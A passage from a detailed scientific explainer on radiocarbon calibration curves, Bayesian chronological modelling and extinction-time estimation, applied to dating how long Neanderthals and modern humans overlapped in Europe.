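F = A × e^(−T/8223)

where 8,223 years is the average lifetime that follows from the modern half-life. The laboratory puts F into the standard formula, with Libby's 8,033 years, and gets

radiocarbon age = −8033 × ln F = 0.977 × T − 8033 × ln A

Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Atmospheric 14C/12C changes during the last glacial period from Hulu Cave*, found that the ratio of carbon-14 to carbon-12 in the atmosphere reached 1.70 times its standard modern value between 42,000 and 39,000 years ago. For a bone 41,000 years old, using Libby's half-life lowers the calculated age by about 950 years, and the extra carbon-14 lowers it by another 4,260. The radiocarbon age is therefore about 35,800 years, which is 5,200 years too young and matches the shortfall that Cheng and colleagues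 report.

The level of carbon-14 in the air depends on the Earth's magnetic field, the sun and the carbon cycle. The Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the cosmic rays that produce carbon-14, so more forms when the field is weaker. The sun's magnetic field also shields the Earth, and its strength varies over decades and centuries. The carbon cycle matters because the deep ocean holds far more carbon than the air, and much of it has been away from the air long enough to lose some carbon-14. When the ocean turns over faster, it releases more of this older carbon and the level in the air falls. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the variation over thousands of years to the Earth's magnetic field and a smaller part to the ocean.

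The length of an interval in radiocarbon years depends on how A changed during it. If A had stayed at 1.70, every bone would look too young by a similar amount, and the intervals between bones would be about 2 percent too short. If A was rising, an animal that died later started with more carbon-14 than one that died earlier, so the two bones look further apart in age than they are. By the formula, radiocarbon ages change twice as fast as calendar ages when the carbon-14 in the air grows by about 1.3 percent per century. When it falls by 1.2 percent per century, this cancels out the decay, and animals that died centuries apart have the same radiocarbon age. Specialists call such a period a plateau.

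### How researchers build a calibration curve

To reconstruct past levels of carbon-14, researchers need material that took its carbon from the air and that they can date by another method. Trees are the best source, because each ring takes its carbon from a single growing season. Specialists have counted back year by year for about 12,300 years by matching ring patterns in living trees, old timbers and buried logs. Logs that they place in time by their carbon-14 extend the record to about 13,900 years ago, roughly a third of the way back to the last Neanderthals.

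Older logs survive, but no continuous sequence of rings connects them to the present. Researchers can count the exact number of years between two measurements on such a log, but they can't tell from the rings alone when the tree lived. The most useful logs are kauri, large conifers whose trunks have lain in New Zealand's swamps for tens of thousands of years. To date a "floating" series like this, researchers compare it with other records and find where the rises and dips in carbon-14 match. They also correct for the Southern Hemisphere's slightly lower carbon-14 level, which makes New Zealand wood look about 40 years older than northern wood of the same age.

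Most of the calendar ages in the older part of the curve come from stalagmites in Hulu Cave, near Nanjing, China. The stalagmites grew in layers, which have been dated by both radiocarbon and uranium-thorium, with the uranium-thorium date serving as the calendar age. Cheng and colleagues used two stalagmites to extend this record to about 54,000 years ago, the limit of radiocarbon dating.

A stalagmite gets some of its carbon from limestone dissolved by water seeping into the cave. That carbon is so old that it has no carbon-14 left, so even a new layer looks old. Where a younger Hulu stalagmite overlaps with the tree rings, its radiocarbon ages exceed theirs by about 480 years, and this excess varies by only about 50 years. Two stalagmites from the Bahamas have excesses of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 years, which vary by 200 to 300 years. The Hulu excess is probably low and steady because iron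 oxides have replaced much of the limestone above that part of the cave.

Researchers can test this correction against tree rings only for the last 14,000 years, and they assume that it was about the same in earlier periods. Other archives provide a partial check. Lake Suigetsu in Japan has annual layers of sediment containing leaves and twigs, which took their carbon directly from the air, and marine sediments contain the shells of tiny sea creatures. But researchers adjusted the Suigetsu layer count partly to fit Hulu, and they dated the marine sediments by matching their climate swings to those in the Hulu stalagmites, so the calendar ages in this part of the curve depend heavily on one cave. The volcanic eruption near Naples is a more independent test because geologists dated it without carbon-14, and its radiocarbon age agrees well with the curve.

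The IntCal Working Group, an international team, combines these archives. For IntCal20, it fitted a flexible curve through almost 13,000 measurements, allowing for errors in both the radiocarbon and the calendar ages. The curve applies to the whole Northern Hemisphere, because air mixes quickly and regional differences are probably less than about 20 years.

To calibrate a bone with radiocarbon age R, a computer program compares R with the curve's value C(T) at each calendar age T. The probability of each calendar age is proportional to

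(1/S) × e^(−(R − C(T))² / 2S²)

where S² is the square of the laboratory's error plus the square of the curve's own error at that point. The program then reports the calendar ages that together hold 68 or 95 percent of the probability. Where the curve is steep, few calendar ages fit the measurement and the range is narrow. On a plateau many fit, and the range is wide.

### What IntCal20 changed

According to the 14CHRONO Centre at Queen's University Belfast, the 2004 version of the calibration curve went back only 26,000 years. The 2009 version reached 50,000 years and was revised in 2013, and the 2020 version reached 55,000. So when Mellars compared the two time scales in 2006, no agreed curve covered the last Neanderthals, and researchers had to choose between several that disagreed.

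IntCal20 differs from IntCal13 in this period mainly because of the longer Hulu record, the use of kauri wood and a new statistical method. It also excludes all corals more than 25,000 years old, because fresh water had probably altered some of them while the sea level was low. Between about 34,000 and 42,000 years ago, IntCal20 gives calendar ages up to 700 years older than IntCal13 does, but between 42,000 and 50,000 years ago its ages can be more than 1,000 years younger. Four fossils illustrate the change, with calendar ranges at 68 percent probability.

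| Fossil | Radiocarbon age (BP) | IntCal13 (cal BP) | IntCal20 (cal BP) | Shift of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oase, Romania (modern human) | 34,950 ± 990 | 40,670–38,520 | 41,180–39,190 | 590 years older |
| Saint-Césaire, France (Neanderthal) | 36,200 ± 750 | 41,550–40,110 | 41,860–40,690 | 445 years older |
| Grotte du Renne, France (Neanderthal) | 36,840 ± 660 | 41,980–40,840 | 42,080–41,270 | 265 years older |
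| Ust'-Ishim, Siberia (modern human) | 41,400 ± 950 | 45,770–44,010 | 44,970–43,340 | 735 years younger |

The new calibration curve moves dates on either side of 42,000 years ago closer together. The earliest modern humans in Europe date from before then and most of the last Neanderthals from after, so the estimated time between them is shorter.

### The Laschamp excursion

About 41,000 years ago, the Earth's magnetic field became very weak and briefly reversed direction. Geologists call this the Laschamp excursion, after a place in central France where lava flows preserve a record of it. According to ScienceAlert's *Earth's magnetic field flipped 42,000 years ago with dramatic consequences*, the field fell to about 28 percent of its normal strength for some 800 years.

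Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *A global environmental crisis 42,000 years ago*, used kauri tree rings to reconstruct the centuries before the reversal. They found that carbon-14 rose substantially and peaked while Earth's magnetic field was still weakening. According to ScienceAlert, they concluded that the field was weakest before the reversal, at 0 to 6 percent of its normal strength.

Polar ice provides separate evidence that more cosmic rays were reaching the atmosphere. Cosmic rays also produce beryllium-10, which falls with snow and does not pass through the carbon cycle. Its concentration in Greenland ice peaks at about the time of the Laschamp excursion, so a change in the ocean alone cannot explain the extra carbon-14.

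Bard and colleagues measured how this rise affected radiocarbon ages by calculating the slope of IntCal20 (radiocarbon years per calendar year) over sliding windows of 2,000 to 5,000 years. For most of the past 55,000 years the slope is below 1, so radiocarbon ages change more slowly than calendar ages. Between 48,000 and 40,000 years ago it rises to a peak of 1.5 to 2, depending on the window length. In that period, the carbon-14 in the air rose by more than half of its modern level within a few thousand years. The slope is steepest about 43,000 years ago, well before the Laschamp excursion, because it depends on how fast carbon-14 was rising rather than how much there was.

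IntCal13 already had a weaker version of this steep section, but according to Bard and colleagues nobody had noticed it. The steep section covers most of the period in which modern humans replaced Neanderthals, so researchers who calculate an overlap in that period by subtracting one uncalibrated date from another will probably overestimate its length.

### From 6,250 years to 3,960

To show the size of the effect, Bard and colleagues compared the oldest modern human from Bacho Kiro cave in Bulgaria with a late Neanderthal from Saint-Césaire in western France. The Bacho Kiro bone is 42,450 ± 510 radiocarbon years old, and the Saint-Césaire bone is 36,200 ± 750. The difference is 6,250 radiocarbon years, with an error of about 910 (the square root of 510² + 750²).

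| Time scale | Gap between the two fossils (years) |
|---|---|
| Radiocarbon, uncalibrated | 6,250 ± 910 |
| Calendar, with IntCal13 | 5,000 ± 860 |
| Calendar, with IntCal20 | 3,960 ± 710 |

The calendar gap with IntCal20 is 63 percent of the radiocarbon gap, a reduction of 37 percent. (The paper's phrase for this compression, "by about 60%", should read "to about 60%".) The radiocarbon gap is 2,300 years longer because the Neanderthal lived in air with roughly a third more carbon-14 than the person at Bacho Kiro, which makes the Neanderthal's bone look younger.

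IntCal20, the new calibration curve, shortened the calendar estimate of the overlap by about 1,000 years, from 5,000 to 3,960. A little under half of that reduction came from an older date for Saint-Césaire, and the rest from a younger date for Bacho Kiro. *Dilatation du temps radiocarbone, géodynamo et préhistoire* (2020), a Collège de France press release, describes the overlap as falling from more than six millennia to less than four. This exaggerates the curve's effect because the longer figure is in radiocarbon years, not calendar years.

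Calibration does not remove the uncertainty in the original measurements, so the gap could still be anywhere from about 2,500 to 5,400 years at 95 percent probability. The gap also depends on the choice of fossils. Using the Neanderthal from the Grotte du Renne instead of the one from Saint-Césaire would shorten it by about 400 years. If any younger carbon remains in the Saint-Césaire bone, the true gap is also shorter.

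Calibration shrinks the interval between the two fossils but keeps them in the same order. As long as the curve rises with age, however steeply, a bone with an older radiocarbon age also has an older calendar age. A steep section makes events easier to distinguish, because two layers formed 500 years apart differ by 750 to 1,000 radiocarbon years where the slope is 1.5 to 2. Errors shrink on conversion for the same reason. The date of a Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France has an error of 270 years in radiocarbon time, 250 in calendar time with IntCal13 and only 160 with IntCal20.

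The 3,960-year figure does not show that Neanderthals and modern humans lived near each other for that long, because Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire are about 2,000 kilometres apart. If modern humans had spread west at an average of half a kilometre a year, and Neanderthals had left each valley just before they arrived, the two fossils could differ in age by the same amount without the populations ever meeting. Bard and colleagues therefore advise anyone studying cultural or genetic exchange to compare neighbouring sites within a region.

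### Finer detail and the next curve

The newer kauri measurements came too late to be included in the IntCal20 curve. Around 42,000 years ago, IntCal20 has roughly one measurement every 120 to 250 years, with errors of 250 to 350 years, while the kauri series has one every 40 years, with errors of 120 to 220 years. Talamo and colleagues replaced IntCal20 with the kauri data between 43,977 and 41,116 cal BP and recalibrated the dates of several fossils.

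The substitution adds many small rises and dips to a smooth stretch of the curve, so one radiocarbon age can match several separate periods. A Bacho Kiro bone with a radiocarbon age of 40,600 ± 420 has a single 68 percent range with IntCal20, from 44,080 to 43,240 cal BP. With the kauri data, that range splits into five between 44,190 and 43,130 cal BP, and the most likely has a probability of only 27 percent. The 95 percent limits move by no more than 40 years. The main range of the oldest Bacho Kiro bone also hardly changes, because it lies beyond the kauri section.

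Because of these dips, radiocarbon ages may not give the correct order of events only a century or two apart. Where the curve briefly reverses, the older of two bones can have the younger radiocarbon age. Some of the dips are probably measurement noise, since Talamo and colleagues used the kauri data without smoothing it.

As of August 2026, IntCal20 was still the standard curve. IntCal's *Working group* page lists the researchers preparing the next update, which they had not yet released.

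Dates in older studies are still based on older calibration curves. Higham and colleagues' 2014 continental model used IntCal13, while Devièse and colleagues (2021) and Djakovic and colleagues (2022) used IntCal20. IntCal20 gives older ages around the 2014 end date for the Mousterian, so the same measurements would now probably put the end a few hundred years earlier. Mixing curves can also distort estimates of overlap. For example, subtracting an IntCal13 date for Saint-Césaire from an IntCal20 date for Bacho Kiro would add about 450 years to the gap.

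## Estimating an end date from many dates

A calibrated radiocarbon date gives the probable age of one bone. The end of the Neanderthals is harder to date, because the last ones to use a cave are probably somewhat more recent than any bone archaeologists have dated there. Using the youngest date from each site is also unreliable, because random error often makes that date too young. If ten bones have the same true age and each date has an error of ± 500 years, the youngest date will be about 770 years too young on average. With 20 bones, the average error grows to about 930 years, so adding dates makes this method less accurate.

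Archaeologists use a Bayesian age model to combine all the dates from a site with what they know about its layers. The model applies Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

For age models, the rule is

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior expresses what researchers know about the ages apart from the measurements. The likelihood is the probability of the laboratory's result if the bone had a particular age, and the calibration formula supplies it. The posterior is the probability of that age after combining the two.

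In archaeology, the most useful prior information is usually the order of events. Historic England's *Bayesian Chronological Modelling* gives the example of a grave that cuts through another and must therefore be later. In an undisturbed cave, the lower layers formed first. Bronk Ramsey (2009), in *Bayesian Analysis of Radiocarbon Dates*, expresses this knowledge as a factor that equals 1 when a set of ages is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

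In an invented example, three layers, one above another, contain one bone each, and all three bones give the same date, centred on 41,000 years ago. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the bones' true ages are whole thousands of years and all different. For each bone, the measurement alone gives a 10 percent chance of 39,000 years, 20 percent of 40,000, 40 percent of 41,000, 20 percent of 42,000 and 10 percent of 43,000.

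With five possible ages for each bone, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, but only ten of them have ages that increase from top to bottom. The prior probability of the other 115 is zero. The combination 40,000 (top), 41,000 (middle) and 42,000 (bottom) has a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.016. The likelihoods of the ten permitted combinations add up to 0.064, so this one has a posterior probability of 0.016 / 0.064, or 25 percent. The last three columns of the table give the posterior probability of each age for each bone, which is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the combinations in which the bone has that age.

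| Age (years) | Any bone, measurement alone | Top bone | Middle bone | Bottom bone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 10% | 43.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 20% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 0 |
| 41,000 | 40% | 12.5% | 56.2% | 12.5% |
| 42,000 | 20% | 0 | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| 43,000 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 43.8% |

Each bone now has three possible ages instead of five. The average age is about 39,700 years for the top bone and 42,300 for the bottom one. Because the three measurements were identical, this 2,600-year difference comes entirely from the order of the layers. If burrowing animals had mixed the layers and all three bones were 41,000 years old, the model would wrongly produce the same difference.

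### Phases and boundaries

A layer often contains several dated bones whose order nobody knows. Modellers treat them as a phase, a group of events that lies between a start boundary and an end boundary. Usually no sample dates the boundaries directly, so the program estimates them from the dates in between.

In the standard version, the uniform phase, each bone is equally likely to come from any year between the boundaries. The prior for n bones is then

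prior ∝ 1 / (length of the phase)ⁿ

as long as every bone falls inside the phase. For the same ten bone ages, a phase twice as long is therefore 1,024 times less probable, which keeps the boundaries close to the dates. But they do not coincide with the first and last dates. If ten bones are scattered at random over 5,000 years, the average gap between the youngest bone and the end of the phase is about 450 years, so the model puts the end boundary somewhat later than the youngest bone.

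Treating the ten dates as unrelated builds in a strong bias toward long spans, even though it may look more cautious. There are many more ways to scatter ten ages over a long period than over a short one. Before any measurement, a span of 4,000 years would count as 256 times more probable than a span of 2,000. Bronk Ramsey thinks this is why nearly everyone who looks at a list of calibrated dates from one phase overestimates the phase's length. According to the *Operations* page of its manual, OxCal displays a warning when a user puts events in order without grouping them.

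Most studies in this field use OxCal, a program that Bronk Ramsey wrote at Oxford. A model with 20 events, each of which could fall in any of 100 five-year intervals, has 10⁴⁰ possible combinations of ages, too many for the program to check. Instead, it moves through the combinations at random, visiting each one in proportion to its posterior probability. After 100,000 to a million steps, these visits give a good estimate of the age of each bone and boundary. A 95 percent range for an end boundary covers 95 percent of the visits.

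### Dates that do not fit

Some dates in any large set will be wrong for their layer, because of contamination or because the object moved. One way to handle them, described in *Dealing with Outliers and Offsets in Radiocarbon Dating* (Bronk Ramsey 2009), is to remove them by hand, using an agreement index as a guide. Researchers should consider rejecting a date that scores below 60 percent, although about one date in 20 is likely to score that low by chance.

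The alternative is to give every date a prior probability of being wrong, typically 5 percent, and let the program revise it using the other dates. The more a date conflicts with the rest, the less it influences the result. Bronk Ramsey tried this on 11 dates that should all have been the same age, because they came from one context at Tell Qasile in Israel. The program gave two dates an outlier probability of 100 percent and a third 62 percent, while the other eight stayed at or below 33 percent.

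Researchers can also combine the two approaches. In a model of La Ferrassie, a Neanderthal site in southwestern France, Talamo and colleagues excluded six samples by setting their outlier probability to 100 percent in advance. The program then calculated an outlier probability of 88 percent for one of the remaining dates.

These calculations can identify a date that disagrees with its neighbours but not why it disagrees. They also miss errors that shift all the dates in the same direction. If every bone in a layer contains a small amount of younger carbon, the dates may agree so well with one another that none looks like an outlier.

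### The 2014 dating project

Over six years, Higham and colleagues used these methods to obtain 196 radiocarbon measurements from 40 sites, mostly in western Europe but as far away as Ksar Akil in Lebanon and Mezmaiskaya Cave in the Russian Caucasus. They chose sites with late or final Mousterian layers, and also dated Châtelperronian and Uluzzian layers that came after the Mousterian. The laboratory ultrafiltered the bone collagen and treated charcoal with the harsher ABOx-SC method. Bone preservation varied widely, with collagen content ranging from about 1 to 14.9 percent by weight.

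The team set aside earlier dates from Vindija, Zafarraya and Mezmaiskaya that newer measurements had shown to be much too young. It also tried to reproduce the late dates from southern Iberia and failed in every case. Pettitt and Zilhão, in *Problematising Bayesian approaches to prehistoric chronologies* (2015), point out that the study's discussion of overlap leaves out Kent's Cavern, in southwestern England. Higham had earlier used animal bones from a 1920s excavation there to argue that a human jaw from the cave belonged to a very early modern human. Pettitt and Zilhão consider the site too disturbed and too badly recorded to date anything by association.

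The team first modelled each site separately, using the order of its layers, to obtain an end boundary for the Mousterian there. It then treated these site boundaries as events in one large phase and estimated when that phase ended. This avoided assuming that the Mousterian ended everywhere at once. Bronk Ramsey considers it safe to assume that a layer of volcanic ash has the same date everywhere, but not that a cultural change does, because cultural changes may spread gradually.

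| Modelled event | 95% range (cal BP) |
|---|---|
| Uluzzian replaces Mousterian at Fumane, northeastern Italy | 44,800–43,950 |
| Mousterian ends at Mochi and Bombrini, on the Italian–French border | 41,460–40,500 |
| Mousterian ends across all dated sites | 41,030–39,260 |
| Mousterian and Châtelperronian both end | 40,890–39,220 |

At 68 percent probability, the range for the end of the Mousterian narrows to 40,800–40,000 cal BP. Adding the Châtelperronian moves the 95 percent limits by only 140 and 40 years. So the estimated end date for Neanderthals hardly depends on whether they made the Châtelperronian.

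Higham and colleagues say the Mousterian ended at a very similar time from the Black Sea to the Atlantic, but also that it ended at different times in different regions. Both descriptions are fair, depending on the scale. The midpoints for Fumane and for Mochi and Bombrini are about 3,400 years apart, which is small compared with the 10,000 years of late survival that archaeologists once accepted for southern Iberia, but is still more than a hundred human generations.

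The contrast between the Italian sites is the clearest evidence that the Mousterian ended at different times in different places, because the two ranges are at least 2,490 years apart. In northern Spain, the Mousterian at Abric Romaní and L'Arbreda also ended considerably later than at Fumane. When the team ordered the site boundaries statistically, it found significant differences between several regions. The Natural History Museum in London, one of whose archaeologists worked on the project, interpreted the pattern as a series of local extinctions rather than a rapid takeover. More recent dating at Mochi has made the Italian contrast less certain, because it places the change from Mousterian to later industries there sometime between 44,300 and 41,100 years ago, which overlaps with the range for Fumane.

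### How subtraction gives 2,600 to 5,400 years

Higham and colleagues estimated the overlap by comparing two boundaries. They took the start of the Uluzzian at Grotta del Cavallo in southern Italy as the arrival of modern humans, and the combined end of the Mousterian and Châtelperronian as the disappearance of Neanderthals. The difference was 2,600 to 5,400 years at 95 percent probability.

Rough arithmetic gives almost the same answer. The paper puts modern humans in Mediterranean Europe by about 45,000 to 43,000 cal BP, with a midpoint of 44,000. The midpoint for the last Neanderthals is 40,055, about 3,950 years later. The uncertainties are roughly 1,000 and 835 years, respectively. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1,300 years, so the overlap is between 2,650 and 5,250 years. Subtracting the extreme values directly would give a wider range,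 2,110 to 5,780 years, but the two dates are unlikely to lie at opposite extremes.

The subtraction is valid only if modern humans made the Uluzzian. If Neanderthals made it, the overlap would have to be counted from the Protoaurignacian, about 42,000 years ago, and would shrink to about 2,000 years. The Uluzzian assumption matters less than it did in 2014, because modern human fossils from Bacho Kiro are now directly dated to as early as about 45,000 years ago. The calculation is also valid only if Neanderthals alone made the Mousterian in Europe. If modern humans left some of the latest Mousterian layers, Neanderthals disappeared earlier and the overlap was shorter.

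Even if both assumptions are right, the result, like the gap between Bacho Kiro and Saint-Césaire, is an overlap for the whole continent. It runs from the first modern humans in one Italian cave to the last Neanderthals at any of the dated sites. Higham and colleagues found almost no reliable case of a Châtelperronian or Uluzzian layer lying between two Mousterian ones, as might happen if two populations had taken turns using a cave. They concluded that the two populations must have lived at least partly apart. The University of Oxford's press statement *Neanderthals and modern humans ‘overlapped’ in Europe for up to 5,400 years* (2014) also reports no evidence that the two lived closely together, although it describes the overlap as "ample time" for interaction and interbreeding.

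Pettitt and Zilhão argue that overlapping dates do not show that the Mousterian and Châtelperronian industries coexisted. At every site that has both, the Châtelperronian lies above the Mousterian. Dates from this period can at best distinguish events a thousand years apart, so the date ranges of the two industries would overlap even if the Mousterian had ended before the Châtelperronian began.

This objection is weaker against comparisons between individual sites than against an overlap that researchers infer from two pooled date ranges, where it is strong. Higham and colleagues found that the Châtelperronian at Arcy-sur-Cure began significantly earlier than the Mousterian ended at Abric Romaní and at Geissenklösterle, a cave in Germany. The order of layers within each cave does not rule that out. However, the comparison depends on how well excavators separated the layers at Arcy-sur-Cure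 and Geissenklösterle, which archaeologists dispute for both caves.

### An even spread of sites

A uniform phase reasonably describes a population that left traces at a steady rate until it vanished. But according to the University of Oxford statement, Neanderthals may have survived "in dwindling populations in pockets of Europe". If they did, their last centuries left few sites, a sample of 40 could easily miss those sites, and the real end was later than the modelled one.

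Bronk Ramsey's program offers other shapes for such cases. In a ramped phase, the number of events rises or falls steadily, and in a normal phase it builds up slowly and tails off. An exponential phase suits the antlers used as picks to dig the ditch at Stonehenge, since most were probably only a little older than the ditch and a few were much older. When the right shape is unclear, Bronk Ramsey advises trying several and comparing the results. Pettitt and Zilhão complain that archaeologists almost never do this. Other methods are designed to estimate how long a population outlived its last known site.

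### Mixed layers

Pettitt and Zilhão mainly criticize the prior information, summarizing the problem as "garbage in, garbage out". If the layers were not in the assumed order, or the samples had nothing to do with people, a precise result means little. They argue that cave layers from this period often built up over long intervals and lost material to erosion, and that objects often moved between layers, so researchers should expect misplaced samples as a rule.

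At Les Cottés, a cave in western France, the estimated end of the Mousterian depends on which samples are used. Models that included bones chewed by carnivores put it late enough to overlap with modern humans. When Discamps, Gravina and Teyssandier used only bones that people had worked or cut, the Mousterian dated older and the overlap disappeared. They call this effect "dragging", because the unsuitable dates pull the estimated boundary toward them.

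At Geissenklösterle, critics dispute the meaning of a boundary as well as the layers. An earlier model by Higham's team put the start of the Aurignacian there between 43,060 and 41,480 cal BP, and the team concluded that modern humans were present by about 42,500. Pettitt and Zilhão reply that a start boundary comes before the first dated object, so it gives only a maximum age for the Aurignacian, which could have begun after 41,480. The same reasoning applies to the continental overlap, which is longer when calculated from start and end boundaries than from the first and last dated objects. The extra time is justified if the dated objects are a fair sample of what people left behind, but not if the layers are mixed.

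The overlap figure is especially vulnerable to this problem because one end of it depends on Cavallo. The researchers who built the original model for the cave's Uluzzian layers used eight dated shells and acknowledged that one was already old when it reached the cave. Pettitt and Zilhão add that the others came from badly disturbed deposits, where a sample that seemed to be in its original place turned out to be only about 19,000 years old. The end date for the Mousterian is more reliable because it does not depend on Cavallo in this way.

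Higham and co-workers argued in 2010 that a long series of dates can be used to test for mixing, because disturbed layers produce more scatter than measurement error can explain. This argument is strong for thoroughly dated caves such as Arcy-sur-Cure, although researchers disagreed about the result there. The team took the scatter as evidence of mixing, while three other groups argued that any mixing was minimal. The argument is less convincing for the 2014 project as a whole, which had 196 measurements from 40 sites, or about five per site.

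Higham also answered Discamps and colleagues in *Reply to: 'In the eye of the beholder'* (2019), written with Heep and first published online in 2017. Higham and Heep defended the models, tested a modified version of the one for La Quina in western France and responded to criticism of their dating in southern Germany. Discamps, Gravina and Teyssandier (2018) were not persuaded and responded in *Comments on Higham and Heep (2017)*.

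### Regions with few dates or none

Most of the 20 entries in the project's chart of Mousterian end boundaries are for France, northern Spain and Italy. None are for the seven sites the team examined in Gibraltar and in central, eastern and southern Spain. Higham and colleagues therefore call for more dates before anyone decides whether Neanderthals lasted longer in southern Iberia than elsewhere.

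The map shows almost no dated sites in eastern Europe. The only one between Germany and the Caucasus is Lakonis, in southern Greece. The team did not date the Szeletian and Bohunician, two central and eastern European industries from the same period, or the sites near the Arctic Circle where other archaeologists have reported late Mousterian tools. The Natural History Museum mentions Siberia as another region where evidence of late survivors might still turn up. Chris Stringer, a human origins specialist at the museum, nevertheless considered the overall pattern clear, with Neanderthals "largely, and perhaps entirely" gone from their known range by 39,000 years ago.

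According to The Scientist's *When the Neanderthals Disappeared*, Higham and colleagues had secured five years of funding to extend the dating east into Asia. Higham later worked on *The Late Middle and Early Upper Palaeolithic in Crimea (Ukraine)*, a review of the proposal that Crimea was a Neanderthal refuge. A single reliable Neanderthal date of 37,000 cal BP from any of these regions would show that the continental end date is too early, no matter how many dates from France agree with that end date.

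### Younger carbon and an older calibration curve

In the University of Oxford statement, Higham said the team had "finally resolved the timing" of the disappearance. Later work has changed some of the evidence. Hydroxyproline dating gave older dates for the Neanderthals from Spy, one of the 20 sites on the chart.

Pettitt and Zilhão warned in 2015 that the shape of the calibration curve might still change and that modelling could magnify any errors in it. The project used IntCal13, and switching to IntCal20 shortens the overlap. If the date for the last Neanderthals became about 450 years older, as the Saint-Césaire fossil's did, and the date for the first modern humans became about 700 years younger, as Ust'-Ishim's did, the midpoint of the overlap estimate would fall from 4,000 years to about 2,850. This figure is rough because the Cavallo dates come from seashells, which need a separate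 marine calibration curve.

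## Allowing for the first and last people never found

The standard Bayesian end boundary assumes a steady rate of finds until the end, which is unlikely for a dying population. Saltré, Brook and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainties in dating constrain model choice for inferring extinction time from fossil records*, note that in modern extinctions population size tends to fall exponentially towards the end. The chance of finding a fossil falls with it, so the known record of a species ends before the species dies out. Palaeontologists call this the Signor-Lipps effect, after the two researchers who described it in 1982.

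The same problem affects arrivals. The first modern humans in a region were probably few, and one of their bones had to survive for more than 40,000 years, turn up in an excavation and still contain collagen for us to date it. Modern humans therefore almost always arrived earlier than their oldest known site, and Neanderthals almost always survived later than their youngest known remains. Both gaps shorten the observed overlap. If modern humans arrived 400 years before their oldest known site, and Neanderthals survived for 500 years after their youngest known remains, an observed overlap of 1,000 years was really 1,900.

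Unlike missing finds, random dating error makes the overlap look longer, because it tends to make the youngest date too young and the oldest too old. Near 40,000 years ago, this effect can be as large as that of missing finds, so correcting only for missing finds can make an estimate worse.

### Optimal linear estimation

Conservation biologists face a similar problem when nobody has seen a rare animal for years. The last confirmed sighting of a dodo was in 1662, and the one before it was 24 years earlier. In 2003 David Roberts and Andrew Solow used the ten most recent sightings to estimate that the bird died out around 1690. *Estimating extinction time using dodos as a case study* (2012) reproduces their calculation, with a 95 percent interval from 1669 to 1799.

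The method, optimal linear estimation, relies on a result from extreme value statistics. The last few dates in a complete record approximately follow the Weibull family of distributions, whatever the shape of the whole record. A researcher therefore needs to know only how the last few dates are spaced, not how the whole population rose and fell.

Let T₁ be the youngest date, T₂ the next youngest, and so on to Tₖ, the oldest of the k dates in the calculation. The estimated end is a weighted sum,

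end = a₁T₁ + a₂T₂ + … + aₖTₖ

in which the weights add up to 1. They depend on k and on a shape parameter v, which measures the spacing:

v = 1/(k − 1) × the sum of ln[(Tₖ − T₁)/(Tᵢ − T₁)] for i = 2 to k − 1

The weights are then

a = Λ⁻¹e / (eᵀΛ⁻¹e)

where e is a column of k ones and Λ is a symmetric k × k matrix with entries Γ(2v + i)Γ(v + j) / [Γ(v + i)Γ(j)] for j ≤ i. The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions. If the Weibull form holds, no other weights that add up to 1 give a smaller expected squared error, which is why the method is called optimal.

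When v = 1, the matrix algebra reduces to

end = T₁ − (Tₖ − T₁)/k

The youngest date then has a weight of 1 + 1/k, the oldest has −1/k, and the others affect the result only through v. The table applies the method to two invented sets of five sites that have the same youngest and oldest dates.

| Dates of the sites (cal BP) | v | Estimated end | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000; 41,100; 41,300; 41,610; 42,000 | 1.0 | 40,800 | 39,500 |
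| 41,000; 41,450; 41,500; 41,600; 42,000 | 0.5 | 40,450 | 37,600 |

In the first set, the last few sites are close together in date. If people had stayed much longer, another site should have turned up, so the estimated end is only 200 years after the last one. In the second set, the last two sites are 450 years apart. Finds were already rare by then, so a long gap after the last site is less surprising, and the estimated end is 550 years after it.

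The limit in the last column is T₁ − (Tₖ − T₁)/(S − 1), where S = (k/3.0)^v and 3.0 is −ln 0.05. If the assumptions hold, the true end falls after this limit in only about 5 of 100 comparable cases. The limit is much later than the last site, compared with the estimate, and it bounds only how late the end could be.

Key, Roberts and Jarić (2021), in *Reconstructing the full temporal range of archaeological phenomena from sparse data*, introduced optimal linear estimation to a wide archaeological audience. They argue that most Bayesian techniques only refine the ages of known finds and do not reconstruct the undiscovered part of a record. This claim is too strong for Bayesian models with an end boundary. The more important difference is that optimal linear estimation uses the spacing between the dates to infer how quickly the finds were thinning out.

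### France and northern Spain

Djakovic and colleagues were the first to use the method to estimate an overlap in the Palaeolithic. They collected 66 radiocarbon dates: 28 from seven Châtelperronian sites, 28 from ten Protoaurignacian sites, and ten measured directly on Neanderthal remains (four from France and six from Belgium). They accepted only samples of bone, teeth and antler that had been dated since 2000 with ultrafiltration and had passed the standard collagen checks. Five of the Belgian dates were measured on hydroxyproline. The team recalibrated all the dates with IntCal20.

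It then ran three models. The first used the oldest Protoaurignacian date from each of nine sites and ran backwards in time to estimate when modern humans arrived. The second used the eight youngest Châtelperronian dates, including two from the Grotte du Renne, which has several Châtelperronian layers. The third used the dates of all ten Neanderthals. Taking one date per layer matters because the method assumes independent finds, and bones from the same hearth should count as a single find.

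Djakovic and colleagues ran each model in two versions. One used the mean of each calibrated range. The other drew a random age from each range, calculated the end (or start) from those ages, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They prefer the second because a single mean hides the uncertainty of a range that may span thousands of years. The last column of the table gives the Bayesian boundaries they calculated from the same dates.

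| Event (all ages cal BP) | Estimate from mean dates | Estimate from resampled dates | 5% limit, resampled | Bayesian boundary, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoaurignacian begins | 42,269 | 42,653 | 44,172 | 42,873–41,747 |
| Directly dated Neanderthals end | 40,870 | 40,457 | 38,752 | 41,757–39,859 |
| Châtelperronian ends | 39,894 | 39,798 | 37,572 | 41,081–40,138 |

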